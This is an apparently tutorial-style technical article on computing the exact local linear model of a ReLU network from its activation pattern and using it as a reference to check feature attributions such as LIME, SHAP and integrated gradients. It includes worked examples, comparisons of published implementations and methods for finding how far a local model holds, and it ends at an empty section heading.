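# Using the exact local linear models of ReLU networks to check explanations

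## ReLU networks, linear regions and what an explanation claims

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units all apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the network's input space divides into flat-sided regions, and inside each region the output is exactly a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. Anyone who has the weights can compute that function. In interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP are mostly approximations. Most models have nothing exact to compare these explanations with, but a ReLU network does, at least close to a given input.

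### A bent line from two hidden units

The simplest ReLU network is the multilayer perceptron. Its first layer receives the features, which are numbers that describe the input. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and adds a bias to get its pre-activation, z. The unit then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and passes the result to every unit of the next layer. The output layer also computes a weighted sum plus a bias, but does not apply ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

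Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1), f(x) = 2·h1 − 3·h2

When x is below 0, both pre-activations are negative, so both units output zero and f = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, so f = 2x. Above 1, both are on, and f = 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x. The graph is flat up to x = 0, rises with slope 2 to a height of 2 at x = 1, then falls with slope −1. It bends at 0 and 1 because a pre-activation passes through zero at each of those inputs.

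An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on (positive pre-activation) and which are off. This network has three patterns: (off, off), (on, off) and (on, on). The fourth combination never occurs, since no number is both below 0 and above 1. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, and in this network each region is an interval.

The pre-activation of a first-layer unit is zero along a straight line if there are two inputs, and along a flat surface if there are more. Units in deeper layers add further cuts, which are straight within each region of the earlier layers but can change direction between regions. Every region is therefore a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) shows a network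 with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. The first layer cuts the square of inputs into four quadrants. The second layer cuts one quadrant into 11 pieces and two others into 5 each. It leaves the last one whole, because both first-layer units are off there and the second layer's input is constant. That makes 22 regions, compared with the 64 on/off combinations that would be possible if all six units could switch independently.

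Inside a region no unit switches, so each ReLU either leaves its input alone or deletes it. What remains is a chain of weighted sums, and such a chain collapses into a single one, w·x + b. This is the exact local model, and its coefficient vector w is the slope. (Strictly a function with a constant term is affine rather than linear, but much of the literature uses "linear" for both.)

Some papers use the terms "linear region" or "affine region" in a slightly different sense. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines an affine region as a maximal connected set, with some interior, on which the function is affine, and credits the definition to Montúfar and colleagues. Activation regions can be smaller. If the output weight of h2 in the example were 0 instead of −3, the unit would still switch on at x = 1, but the graph would not bend there, so two activation regions would form one affine region.

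According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), every deep ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise affine function, and every such function can be computed by a deep ReLU network.

### What the explanation methods compute

The explanations considered here are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number meant to measure how much it mattered to a single prediction. Attribution methods define "mattered" in different ways, so their numbers can measure different quantities.

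LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) treats the model as a black box. It generates variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The fitted model's coefficients are the explanation. Because they are rates of change, *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) likens them to gradients.

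SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a baseline, either a reference input or a distribution of inputs, and switches the features one at a time to their actual values. Each feature's attribution is the change in output caused by switching it, averaged over every possible order. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls it generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The common variant KernelSHAP therefore samples combinations of features and estimates the attributions by weighted regression.

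The plain gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. For a classifier, the output is usually the logit, the score before softmax or sigmoid turns it into a probability. In a ReLU network, the gradient at every point inside a region equals the slope of that region's exact local model. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which turns the rate of change into a share of the output credited to that feature, called its contribution.

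Integrated gradients, a proposal of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan from 2017, follows the straight line from a baseline r to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The contribution of feature i is

(x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα

and the contributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(r).

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients at these noisy copies. The average is meant to be more stable than the raw gradient, which can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

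The one-input network is small enough that all six methods can be computed by hand. At x = 2 it outputs 1, and the methods give the following results.

| Method | Settings | Result at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | −1 |
| Gradient times input | none | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | baseline 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | baseline 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | noise spread evenly between −2 and 2 | −0.25 |
| LIME | samples spread evenly from 0 to 4, equal weights | about −0.53 |

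The answers disagree in sign even though the model has a single feature and is completely known, and the arithmetic is correct. The gradient correctly shows that a small increase in x from 2 lowers the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP correctly show that the output at 2 is 1 higher than the output at 0. With the wide spread chosen here, LIME and SmoothGrad blend the slope of −1 with the slope of 2 from the neighbouring region. So an explanation can be wrong only relative to some stated quantity, which makes checking delicate even when the model is fully known.

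Attribution methods often disagree on real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order.

### Where a correct answer could come from

Part of that disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions, and part may be error. Telling the two apart requires a correct answer to compare them with, which nobody has for most models. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) argues that expecting one from a black box is contradictory, because a model whose true feature importances could be extracted would not be a black box or need an explanation method.

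Researchers have often settled for indirect tests of explanations. A typical test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with some neutral value and checks for a large change in the output. A bad score can result from a flaw in either the explanation or the model, which Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, LIME correctly identifies the bird's body as important, and the tester deletes the body. If the classifier still outputs "bird", LIME gets a bad score, even though the problem is that the classifier is unreliable on photographs altered in this way.

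The indirect tests also disagree with one another. They are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not people find it plausible. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that no two of three faithfulness measures are equivalent in how they rank explanations, so the choice of measure can change the ranking.

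The alternative is to compare an explanation directly with a known answer. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) lists the sources of such answers: human annotation, data made under the experimenter's control, and white-box models, whose computation anyone can read directly.

Human annotators mark what they believe matters, such as the pixels that show the animal in a photograph. Comparing an explanation with these marks measures its plausibility, which can differ from its faithfulness to the model. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation would highlight the snow and score badly, while a method that outlines the animal whatever the model does would score well.

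When data is generated from a known formula, the experimenter knows how much each feature contributes to the target, but not whether the trained network computes anything like that formula. The benchmark XAI-Bench, which *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses to score explanations, draws features from a Gaussian distribution and computes the target from them by a linear, non-linear or step-like formula. If two features are strongly correlated, a network can rely on the one that the formula doesn't use and predict almost as well. Akhavan Rahnama shows a similar case in a dataset of Gaussian clusters, where one feature is unimportant for a certain cluster according to the generator, but the perceptron trained on the data uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbours. An explanation that correctly identifies the feature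 as important to the network would be marked wrong if scored against the generator.

If we replace the trained network with one that has different weights, the annotations and the formula behind the data stay the same, but an answer derived from the weights changes. A reference that is the same for every model cannot be the truth about any particular one, so only white-box checks test an explanation against the model itself.

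White-box checks have mostly used simple models, usually logistic regression. Carmichael and Scheirer build additive models, whose output is a sum of separate terms, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) tests LIME on a piecewise linear function with known coefficients. Akhavan Rahnama prefers this kind of evaluation to the others, but fairly objects that the explanation methods were meant for black boxes and that success on a logistic regression does not establish success on a deep network. This objection is much weaker for ReLU networks, because they are the sort of opaque model LIME and SHAP were built for, and at any one input their computation reduces to a linear function that one can write down.

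### From counting regions to checking explanations

Researchers studied linear regions to measure expressivity before they used them to check explanations. Expressivity is how complicated a function a network of a given size can represent. Montúfar and colleagues counted linear regions for this purpose in 2014, and later authors tightened the counts. According to results reviewed by Sudjianto and colleagues, a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of k units each can have on the order of k^(dL) activation patterns, so the number can grow exponentially with depth.

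In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that a piecewise linear network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one for each linear region (a polytope). Their method, OpenBox, computes these classifiers in closed form and uses them as explanations. They required interpretations to be mathematically equivalent to the network and to be similar for similar inputs. Inputs in the same polytope share one classifier, so the second requirement is met within a polytope, but it isn't guaranteed across a boundary.

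Sudjianto and colleagues called their version of the procedure "unwrapping". They released it as a software package, Aletheia, with a case study on credit risk in home lending. They unwrapped only the regions that contain training data, which are far fewer than the theoretical maximum. Many of those regions were tiny, and some contained a single training example.

Both papers presented the exact local model itself as the explanation, as an alternative to LIME and SHAP. More recent work also uses it to judge those methods. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert a whole network into an equivalent decision tree, derive feature importances from it and treat these as ground truth for LIME, SHAP and other methods. They caution that "importance" has several meanings, so a comparison may favour whichever meaning its designers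 prefer, and that the conversion is only approximate for networks with smooth activation functions.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the exact function for each input separately and compare the results with LIME and SHAP. They count agreement with LIME and SHAP as a merit of their own method, which is odd because, if the exact function reproduces every prediction and the methods report the same quantity, a disagreement is evidence against the approximation.

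Other current work studies the regions themselves. *AffineLens* (2026) gives an algorithm for enumerating them. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) merge them into a few larger groups. They consider the exact partition too fine to serve as an explanation, since a trained network can have nearly one activation pattern per input. Checking an explanation at a single input takes one pass through the network to find the activation pattern and then, as Barua and colleagues note, computation that grows only linearly with the number of layers. The check doesn't require enumerating or merging regions.

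## Extracting the exact local model and checking it

Computing the exact local model starts with an ordinary forward pass to find which hidden units are on at the chosen input. Multiplying the layers' weights together, leaving out the units that are off, then gives the slope, and a similar calculation with the biases gives the constant.

### From the activation pattern to a formula

Consider a network with two hidden layers and one output. Let W1, W2 and W3 be the weight matrices of its three layers, where each row holds the incoming weights of one unit, and let b1, b2 and b3 be the biases. The network computes

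z1 = W1 x + b1, h = ReLU(z1)

z2 = W2 h + b2, g = ReLU(z2)

f(x) = W3 g + b3

Applying ReLU does the same as multiplying the pre-activation by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. A diagonal matrix D can hold these multipliers for a whole layer, with a 1 or a 0 on the diagonal for each unit and zeros everywhere else. Then h = D1 z1 and g = D2 z2, and substituting each line into the next gives

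f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

Multiplying out separates the terms that contain x from those that don't:

w = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

Each further hidden layer adds a weight matrix and a D to the product for w, and one more term to b. Sudjianto and colleagues derive the formula for any number of layers. They also discuss the case where every unit in some layer is off. That layer's D is then zero, so w is zero and the output is constant throughout the region.

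Throughout an activation region, w·x + b equals the network's output exactly, however far x is from the original input. Like a first-order Taylor approximation, or tangent, it uses the gradient, w, as its slope. A tangent usually has an error because the function's slope changes from point to point. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 1 is 2x − 1, which gives 1.2 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21. In a ReLU network, the slope can change only when an entry of some D changes, and every D is constant throughout an activation region.

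### The example network at (1, 0.6)

A network with two features and four hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

g1 = ReLU(h1 + 2·h2 − 0.2)

g2 = ReLU(−h1 + h2 + 0.5)

f = g1 − 2·g2 + 0.7

At the input (1, 0.6), the first layer's pre-activations are 0.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, so h = (0.4, 0.6). The second layer's pre-activations are 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.4 and −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7. Both are also positive, so g = (1.4, 0.7). The output is 1.4 − 1.4 + 0.7 = 0.7.

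All four units are on, so D1 and D2 have only ones on their diagonals and drop out of the product. With a semicolon between rows, the weights are W1 = [1, −1; 1, 1], W2 = [1, 2; −1, 1] and W3 = [1, −2]. Then

W2 W1 = [3, 1; 0, 2]

w = W3 W2 W1 = (3, −3)

The biases are b1 = (0, −1), b2 = (−0.2, 0.5) and b3 = 0.7. The first layer's biases add 0 to the constant, the second layer's add −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, and the output bias adds 0.7, so b = −0.5. The exact local model is 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5. At (1, 0.6) it gives 3 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 0.7, which matches the network's output.

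We can also calculate a coefficient by following the paths from its feature to the output. Four paths lead from x1 to f, and the product of the weights along each is 1 (through h1 and g1), 2 (h1 and g2), 2 (h2 and g1) and −2 (h2 and g2). These products add up to 3, the coefficient of x1. A unit that is off removes every path through it.

That happens at (1, 0.2). There h = (0.8, 0.2), and the second layer's pre-activations are 1.0 and −0.1, so g2 is off. The second diagonal entry of D2 is now 0, which zeroes the second row of W2 W1 and leaves w = (3, 1). The constant becomes −2 − 0.2 + 0.7 = −1.5. The local model gives 3 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.7, and the forward pass gives 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7.

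### The gradient shortcut and its cost

In practice there is no need to write out the matrix product. Deep-learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which training uses to find the derivative of the error with respect to the weights. The same routine can return the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and that is w. The constant follows by subtraction:

b = f(x) − w·x

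For the example network at (1, 0.6), this is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5.

Computing the local model by automatic differentiation takes about as much computation as one more forward pass, because of the order in which it multiplies the matrices. OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, builds the product from the input side, so most steps multiply two full matrices. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network on a credit dataset with 35 features, four hidden layers of 40 units and one output. For a network of that size, Chu and colleagues' formulas give 6,200 multiplications to find the activation pattern and 174,240 to compute the local model, about 28 times as many. Automatic differentiation starts from the output side, where the last weight matrix is a single row, so each step multiplies one row by one matrix and the whole product takes only another 6,200 multiplications.

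With the extra work, OpenBox also finds the linear function that gives each hidden unit's pre-activation. These functions define the boundaries of the region.

### Checking the extraction

If w and b are correct, w·x + b should equal the network's output at x up to rounding error, which is a relative difference of around 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic or 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic. The difference can be somewhat larger in a deep network or where large terms cancel.

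However, this check is worthless if b came from the subtraction shortcut, because the outputs then match whatever w is. Suppose a bug returns the slope (2, −2) for the example network at (1, 0.6). Subtraction gives b = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the wrong model outputs 2 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, which matches the network's output exactly.

One remedy is to compute b from the biases. Automatic differentiation can return the derivative of the output with respect to every bias, and these derivatives are the matrix products in the formula for b. Multiplying each bias by its derivative and adding the results gives b without using f(x). In the example, the derivatives are (3, 0) for the first layer, (1, −2) for the second and 1 for the output, so b = 0 − 1.2 + 0.7 = −0.5. This exposes the bug because the wrong model had b = −0.1.

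The other remedy is to test a second point in the same region. At (1.1, 0.5) all four units are still on, and the network outputs 1.3. The correct model gives 3.3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.3, while the wrong one gives 2.2 − 1 − 0.1 = 1.1. A step in the wrong direction can miss the error. The point (1.1, 0.7) is also in the region, but both models correctly give 0.7 there, because raising both features by the same amount doesn't change either model's output. Choosing the direction at random makes such a coincidence very unlikely. The test must also confirm that the activation pattern is the same at the second point, because a correct local model can fail outside its region.

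The check should compare the local model's outputs with the network's. Barua and colleagues support the accuracy of their method partly by noting that its classification accuracy matches the network's. This is a weaker test, because a wrong local model can still pick the right class. If the example network assigned a class by the sign of f, the buggy model would pick the right class at all three points just tested.

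A check often fails because the code computes a slightly different function from the one the tester intended, and rarely because the formula is wrong. For example, dropout, which switches off random units during training, may still be active, or the tester may have taken the gradient of a probability instead of a logit.

These checks don't catch a mismatch in units between an explanation and the reference. Many pipelines, including Barua and colleagues', standardise continuous features by subtracting the mean m_i and dividing by the standard deviation s_i. The slope w_i is then a rate of change per standard deviation. In the original units, the coefficient is w_i/s_i and the constant is b − Σ w_i m_i/s_i. Both versions are exact, but an explanation in one set of units will look wrong when compared with a reference in the other.

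### Pre-activations at or near zero

When a unit's pre-activation z is exactly zero, the input is on a boundary between regions. Sudjianto and colleagues define a unit as on when z ≥ 0, whereas Barua and colleagues require z > 0. The output is the same under either definition, because ReLU(0) = 0, but the slope may differ. In the example network, the pre-activation of h1 is exactly zero at (0.6, 0.6). The slope there is (3, −3) if h1 counts as on and (0, 0) if it counts as off. The constant is −0.5 in both models, and both reproduce the network's output of −0.5.

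The network has no gradient at that point, so neither slope is correct, but software still returns a value. PyTorch and TensorFlow take the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0, which matches the z > 0 rule. Code that builds ReLU from a general-purpose maximum function can return 0.5 instead. The slope at (0.6, 0.6) would then be (1.5, −1.5), which is not the slope in either region. It is safer to report the slopes on both sides or to leave the input out of the comparison.

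Pre-activations are exactly zero more often than one might expect. This happens, for example, when a unit has no bias and all its inputs are zero, as can happen in a blank part of an image.

Pre-activations very close to zero can change sign between runs. Rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change with the batch size or the hardware, so a pre-activation of 10⁻⁹ in one run may be slightly negative in another. The outputs of the two runs will match to many digits, but the slopes may be completely different. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and reusing the activation pattern from a single forward pass removes most such cases. Recording the smallest absolute pre-activation for each input also helps, because inputs where it is no larger than the rounding error can then be set aside.

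### Four implementations of the same formula

OpenBox, Aletheia and two more recent methods, RENTT and Re3, compute the w and b given above. The methods differ mainly in which inputs they compute w and b for and what they store.

OpenBox goes through the training data and finds each example's activation pattern. If the pattern is new, OpenBox stores the local model along with the inequalities that define its region. It can add more models later if an input has a pattern it hasn't stored. Chu and colleagues applied it to a network with 22 hidden units, which could in principle have 2²² patterns, or about four million. The 20,000 training examples produced 266 of them. On 600 test images from each of two clothing datasets, OpenBox's predicted probabilities were the same as the network's.

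Aletheia follows the same procedure and adds statistics for each region, such as the number of training examples in it and how well its local model predicts them. Storing local models saves work only if many inputs share a region, and the amount of sharing varies widely between datasets. In Sudjianto and colleagues' experiments, 1,600 training examples with a single feature shared 64 local models, while about 7,900 training examples in the credit dataset needed 7,423.

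RENTT, which Monke and colleagues published in November 2025, converts a ReLU network into a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit's pre-activation is positive. The path from the root to a leaf defines an activation pattern, and the leaf holds the local model for that pattern. A complete tree for N hidden ReLU units could have 2^N leaves, so RENTT builds only the branches that the training data follow. The tree's outputs matched the network's to machine precision.

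Monke and colleagues compared RENTT's runtime and memory use with those of ECDT, an earlier exact conversion by Nguyen and colleagues, on three small classification datasets. They fitted power laws to the results for the larger networks.

| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime grows with the number of hidden units to the power of | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Memory grows with the number of hidden units to the power of | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
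| Projected runtime at 10,000 hidden units | about 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years |
| Projected memory at 10,000 hidden units | 31 to 630 GB | at least 2 × 10²³ GB |

The advantage is real, but the projections for ECDT shouldn't be taken literally. The number of branches in a complete tree grows exponentially, so the fitted exponent of 19 is mostly a sign that a power law is the wrong curve. The projections for RENTT are also extrapolations, and most of their memory range exceeds the 96 GB of the workstation that ran the experiments. Checking explanations at a few hundred inputs doesn't require the tree, since computing the same w and b takes one backward pass per input.

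Re3, which Barua and colleagues published in January 2026, applies the formula to one input at a time and then reports which units were on and how much each feature contributed. OpenBox's algorithm computes only the local models that the supplied inputs use, so Barua and colleagues overstate its difference from Re3 when they describe OpenBox as computationally demanding because it analyses every linear region. Their tests on tabular data used small networks, with at most 28 hidden units.

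They also applied Re3 to image classifiers with convolutional layers, but only to the fully connected layers at the end. The resulting local model is exact in terms of the 128 features that the convolutional layers extract, so it can't serve as a reference for an explanation in terms of pixels. They chose this restriction, as a local model can also be exact when it includes convolutional layers.

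For most checks, the gradient shortcut with an independently computed b is enough. OpenBox's version takes more computation, but is worth using when the region's boundaries also matter.

### Which networks have an exact local model

The derivation requires every layer to be linear apart from its activation functions, and every activation function to consist of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU is one such function. It multiplies negative values by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero, so the only change is that D contains that number where it would have contained 0. Chu and colleagues cover any activation function made of straight pieces, in which case D holds the slope of the piece that each unit is on, and the intercepts of those pieces are added to the bias terms.

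Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. Monke and colleagues write this as multiplication by one large matrix, in which those weights repeat and most other entries are zero. They also write max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, as a matrix multiplication. If a window holds the values 1, 2, −1 and −4, multiplying by a row with a 1 in the second place and zeros elsewhere gives 2. The position of the largest value is therefore part of the activation pattern, so a region can end where a different value becomes the largest, even if no ReLU switches. A tie for the largest value creates the same ambiguity as a pre-activation of zero.

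Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's values using a mean and a standard deviation. In inference mode, both are stored constants, so the operation is linear (with a constant term) and can merge with the neighbouring weights. In training mode, they come from the current batch and change with x, so the local linear model is no longer exact. Layer normalisation calculates them from the current input even in inference mode, so the derivation never holds for networks that use it.

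*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, by Villani and McBurney (2023), extends the formula to graph convolutional networks, whose layers mix the features of connected points in a graph. For a fixed graph, the mixing and the weights combine into one linear operation on the list of all the points' features. Villani and McBurney also point out that the formula doesn't fit networks that multiply two layers' outputs, as a recurrent design called long short-term memory does. If both outputs depend linearly on x, their product contains squares and cross-products of the features, so no w·x + b can equal it over a whole region, even though every unit stays on or off there.

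The same argument applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They combine information from different parts of a text using attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and applies a softmax to some of them. A transformer therefore has no exact local model of the kind described here, even if its other layers use ReLU. At most, one can extract the exact model of a single ReLU block in terms of the values that enter that block.

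Smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU fail for a simpler reason. Their slope changes continuously, so there are no regions where it stays fixed. Monke and colleagues suggest approximating such a function with straight pieces, but a closer fit needs more pieces, which sharply increases the number of regions.

Most classifiers, including those built entirely from ReLU layers, have one smooth step, the final sigmoid or softmax. All four implementations leave it out of the linear part. Suppose that f in the example network is a logit. The sigmoid turns the output of 0.7 at (1, 0.6) into a probability of 0.668, and the gradient of that probability is about (0.665, −0.665). Using this gradient to predict the probability at (1.1, 0.5) gives 0.801 instead of the true value, 0.786, whereas the linear model of the logit was exact at that point.

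The reference should therefore be the local model of a logit, or of a difference between two logits, and the explanation method should be applied to the same quantity. Re3 also reports contributions to the probability, which Barua and colleagues compute from the derivatives of the softmax and describe as exact, but they are exact only as derivatives at the input being explained. Finding how the probability would change elsewhere in the region requires computing the new logits and then applying the softmax.

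## Finding how far the exact model holds

The exact local model is guaranteed to match the network's output only inside the activation region that contains the input. LIME, SmoothGrad and many other explanation methods query the network at points around the input, so a tester needs to know how far away the region ends. The tester can compute this distance from the network's weights, because the matrix products used to compute the local model also describe the region's boundaries.

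### One inequality for each hidden unit

Throughout a region, every hidden unit's pre-activation is itself a linear function of the input plus a constant:

z_i = a_i·x + c_i

The vector a_i is the gradient of z_i. In the first hidden layer, a_i and c_i are the unit's incoming weights and its bias. In the second, the gradients a_i are the rows of W2 D1 W1 and the constants c_i are the entries of W2 D1 b1 + b2. Each later layer repeats this step with its own weights and biases.

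A unit stays on as long as a_i·x + c_i is positive and off as long as it is negative. The region is therefore the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit. At (1, 0.6) in the example network, all four units are on. Substituting the formulas for h1 and h2 into those for g1 and g2 gives

h1: x1 − x2 > 0

h2: x1 + x2 − 1 > 0

g1: 3·x1 + x2 − 2.2 > 0

g2: 2·x2 − 0.5 > 0

The expressions for g1 and g2 are correct only where h1 and h2 are on, but the inequalities for h1 and h2 already guarantee that. Chu and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer argument to prove that every region is a convex polytope. If z_i is positive at both ends of a straight segment, it is positive everywhere between them, because its value at any point is a weighted average of its values at the ends. The same goes for negative values. So if two inputs have the same activation pattern, the same local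 model holds along the whole segment between them, and a tester only has to check the ends.

The surface on which a unit switches can bend across the input space. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, call such surfaces bent hyperplanes and note that one can cross itself or consist of separate pieces. In the example network, the boundary of g1 follows the line 3·x1 + x2 = 2.2 down to the point (0.6, 0.4), where h2 switches off and the boundary turns to follow x1 − x2 = 0.2.

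Max pooling adds more inequalities. A window of four values adds three, because the largest value must stay above each of the other three.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

A step δ away from the input changes z_i by a_i·δ, and unit i switches once this change cancels z_i. A step of Euclidean length r changes z_i by at most r·‖a_i‖, which happens when the step is parallel to a_i. Unit i therefore can't switch within a distance of |z_i| / ‖a_i‖ of the input.

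The same reasoning works for other ways of measuring a step. The largest change in z_i that a step of length 1 can cause is known as the dual norm of a_i, which we can write as ‖a_i‖*. The boundary distance is then

min over i of |z_i| / ‖a_i‖*

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the length of a step is the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values in a_i. If it is the total absolute change over all features, the dual norm is the largest absolute value in a_i. If a_i is zero, which happens when every unit in the previous layer is off, the pre-activation is constant throughout the region and the code should skip that unit.

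At (1, 0.6), the example network gives these distances:

| Unit | z_i | Gradient | Euclidean | Largest change in one feature | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.4 | (1, −1) | 0.283 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h2 | 0.6 | (1, 1) | 0.424 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| g1 | 1.4 | (3, 1) | 0.443 | 0.35 | 0.467 |
| g2 | 0.7 | (0, 2) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance is (0.8, 0.8), where h1 switches off. It is 0.283 away, so the model 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5 certainly holds at every point closer than that. The nearest unit can change with the norm, and g2 comes first when distance is measured by total change. Raw pre-activations are a poor substitute for distances. The pre-activation of h2 is smaller than that of g2, but the boundary of h2 is further away in Euclidean distance because g2 changes faster as the input moves.

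The boundary distance is the distance to the nearest boundary, and a region can extend much further in other directions. From (1, 0.6), increasing x1 alone never switches any unit. At (100, 0.6), the local model gives 300 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 297.7, which matches the network's output.

*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully connected ReLU network is exactly linear on some ball around every input outside a set of zero volume. The theorem gives no minimum radius for the ball, so the radius must be calculated separately for each input.

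For a large image network, storing a gradient for every hidden unit can take too much memory. A test that uses less memory is to draw random points at a chosen distance from the input and compare their activation patterns with the input's. One mismatch shows that the region ends before that distance in at least one direction. If all the patterns match, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the region extends that far in every direction, since the samples may have missed its narrowest direction.

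### Why redundant inequalities do no harm

Some of the inequalities are redundant because they follow from the others. At (1, 0.2), g2 is off and the other three units are on. The conditions x1 + x2 > 1 and x2 < 0.25 together imply x1 > 0.75, so the inequalities for h1 and g1 hold automatically and the region has only two edges.

The formula gives a distance even for a redundant inequality, but the unit may not switch at that distance. For g1 at (1, 0.2), the distance is 1.0/√10, or 0.316, and the corresponding point is (0.7, 0.1). At that point h2 is off, so 3·x1 + x2 − 2.2 no longer gives g1's pre-activation. The actual pre-activation is 0.4, so g1 is still on. The nearest point where g1 switches is (0.6, 0.4), at a distance of 0.447.

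The minimum comes out right anyway. If a unit's surface lies outside the region, a straight path to it must first leave the region through a real edge, and the unit responsible for that edge has a smaller distance. At (1, 0.2) this unit is g2, which is only 0.05 away. The smallest number is therefore always a true distance, but a tester shouldn't read the others as distances without checking them. (At (1, 0.6) all four happen to be true.)

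Identifying the redundant inequalities takes more work, and isn't needed to calculate the boundary distance. For each unit, Gaines and Bi solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. They loosen that unit's inequality a little, keep all the others, and look for the point furthest past the original limit. If any point lies past it, the inequality forms a face of the region. Otherwise it is redundant. Chu and colleagues also remove redundant inequalities, because they use a region's edges to explain why an input belongs to it.

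In a wide network, most of the inequalities are redundant. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for degenerate choices of weights, the average region has at most 2d faces, where d is the number of input features, however wide or deep the network is. Each face borders one neighbouring region, whose activation pattern differs in a single unit. One of their networks predicts California house prices from 8 features with 128 hidden units. On average, its regions have at most 16 faces, so at least 112 of the 128 inequalities are redundant.

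### Boundaries where the formula stays the same

Crossing an edge doesn't always change the local model. At (0.6, 0.2) in the example network, h2 is off and the other three units are on. The network outputs 0.7 there. The model extracted at (1, 0.6) also gives 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 at that point, although the two points are in different regions.

Switching h2 off leaves the slope at (3, −3) and the constant at −0.5 because h2 reaches the output by two paths that cancel. The path through g1 has a weight of 2 and the path through g2 has a weight of −2, so while g1 and g2 are both on, the output's sensitivity to h2 is 2 − 2 = 0. At (1, 0.2), g2 is off, so the sensitivity to h2 is 2 and switching h2 would change the slope.

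The boundary distance can greatly underestimate how far the exact model holds where an activation region is smaller than the area on which the function is linear. At (0.68, 0.33), the boundary of h2 is 0.007 away, but the formula 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5 holds out to a distance of 0.106, about 15 times as far. A tester can detect such cases with one backward pass, which returns the derivative of the output with respect to each hidden unit's output. If the derivative is zero for the nearest unit, crossing that unit's boundary alone doesn't change the formula. Finding the next boundary then requires new inequalities for the region on the other side. The second-smallest distance computed at (0.68, 0.33), 0.054 for g1, is wrong because the gradient of g1 changes when h2 switches off.

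Trained weights will rarely cancel exactly. Zero sensitivity to a unit more likely means that every path from it to the output passes through some unit that is off, so the weights don't matter. Neighbouring regions can also have local models that differ only slightly. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, cite a 2022 study by Gamba and colleagues, who found that many regions of trained networks have similar linear functions. They conclude that a count of regions can overstate how nonlinear a network is in practice.

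### How many regions hold data, and how large they are

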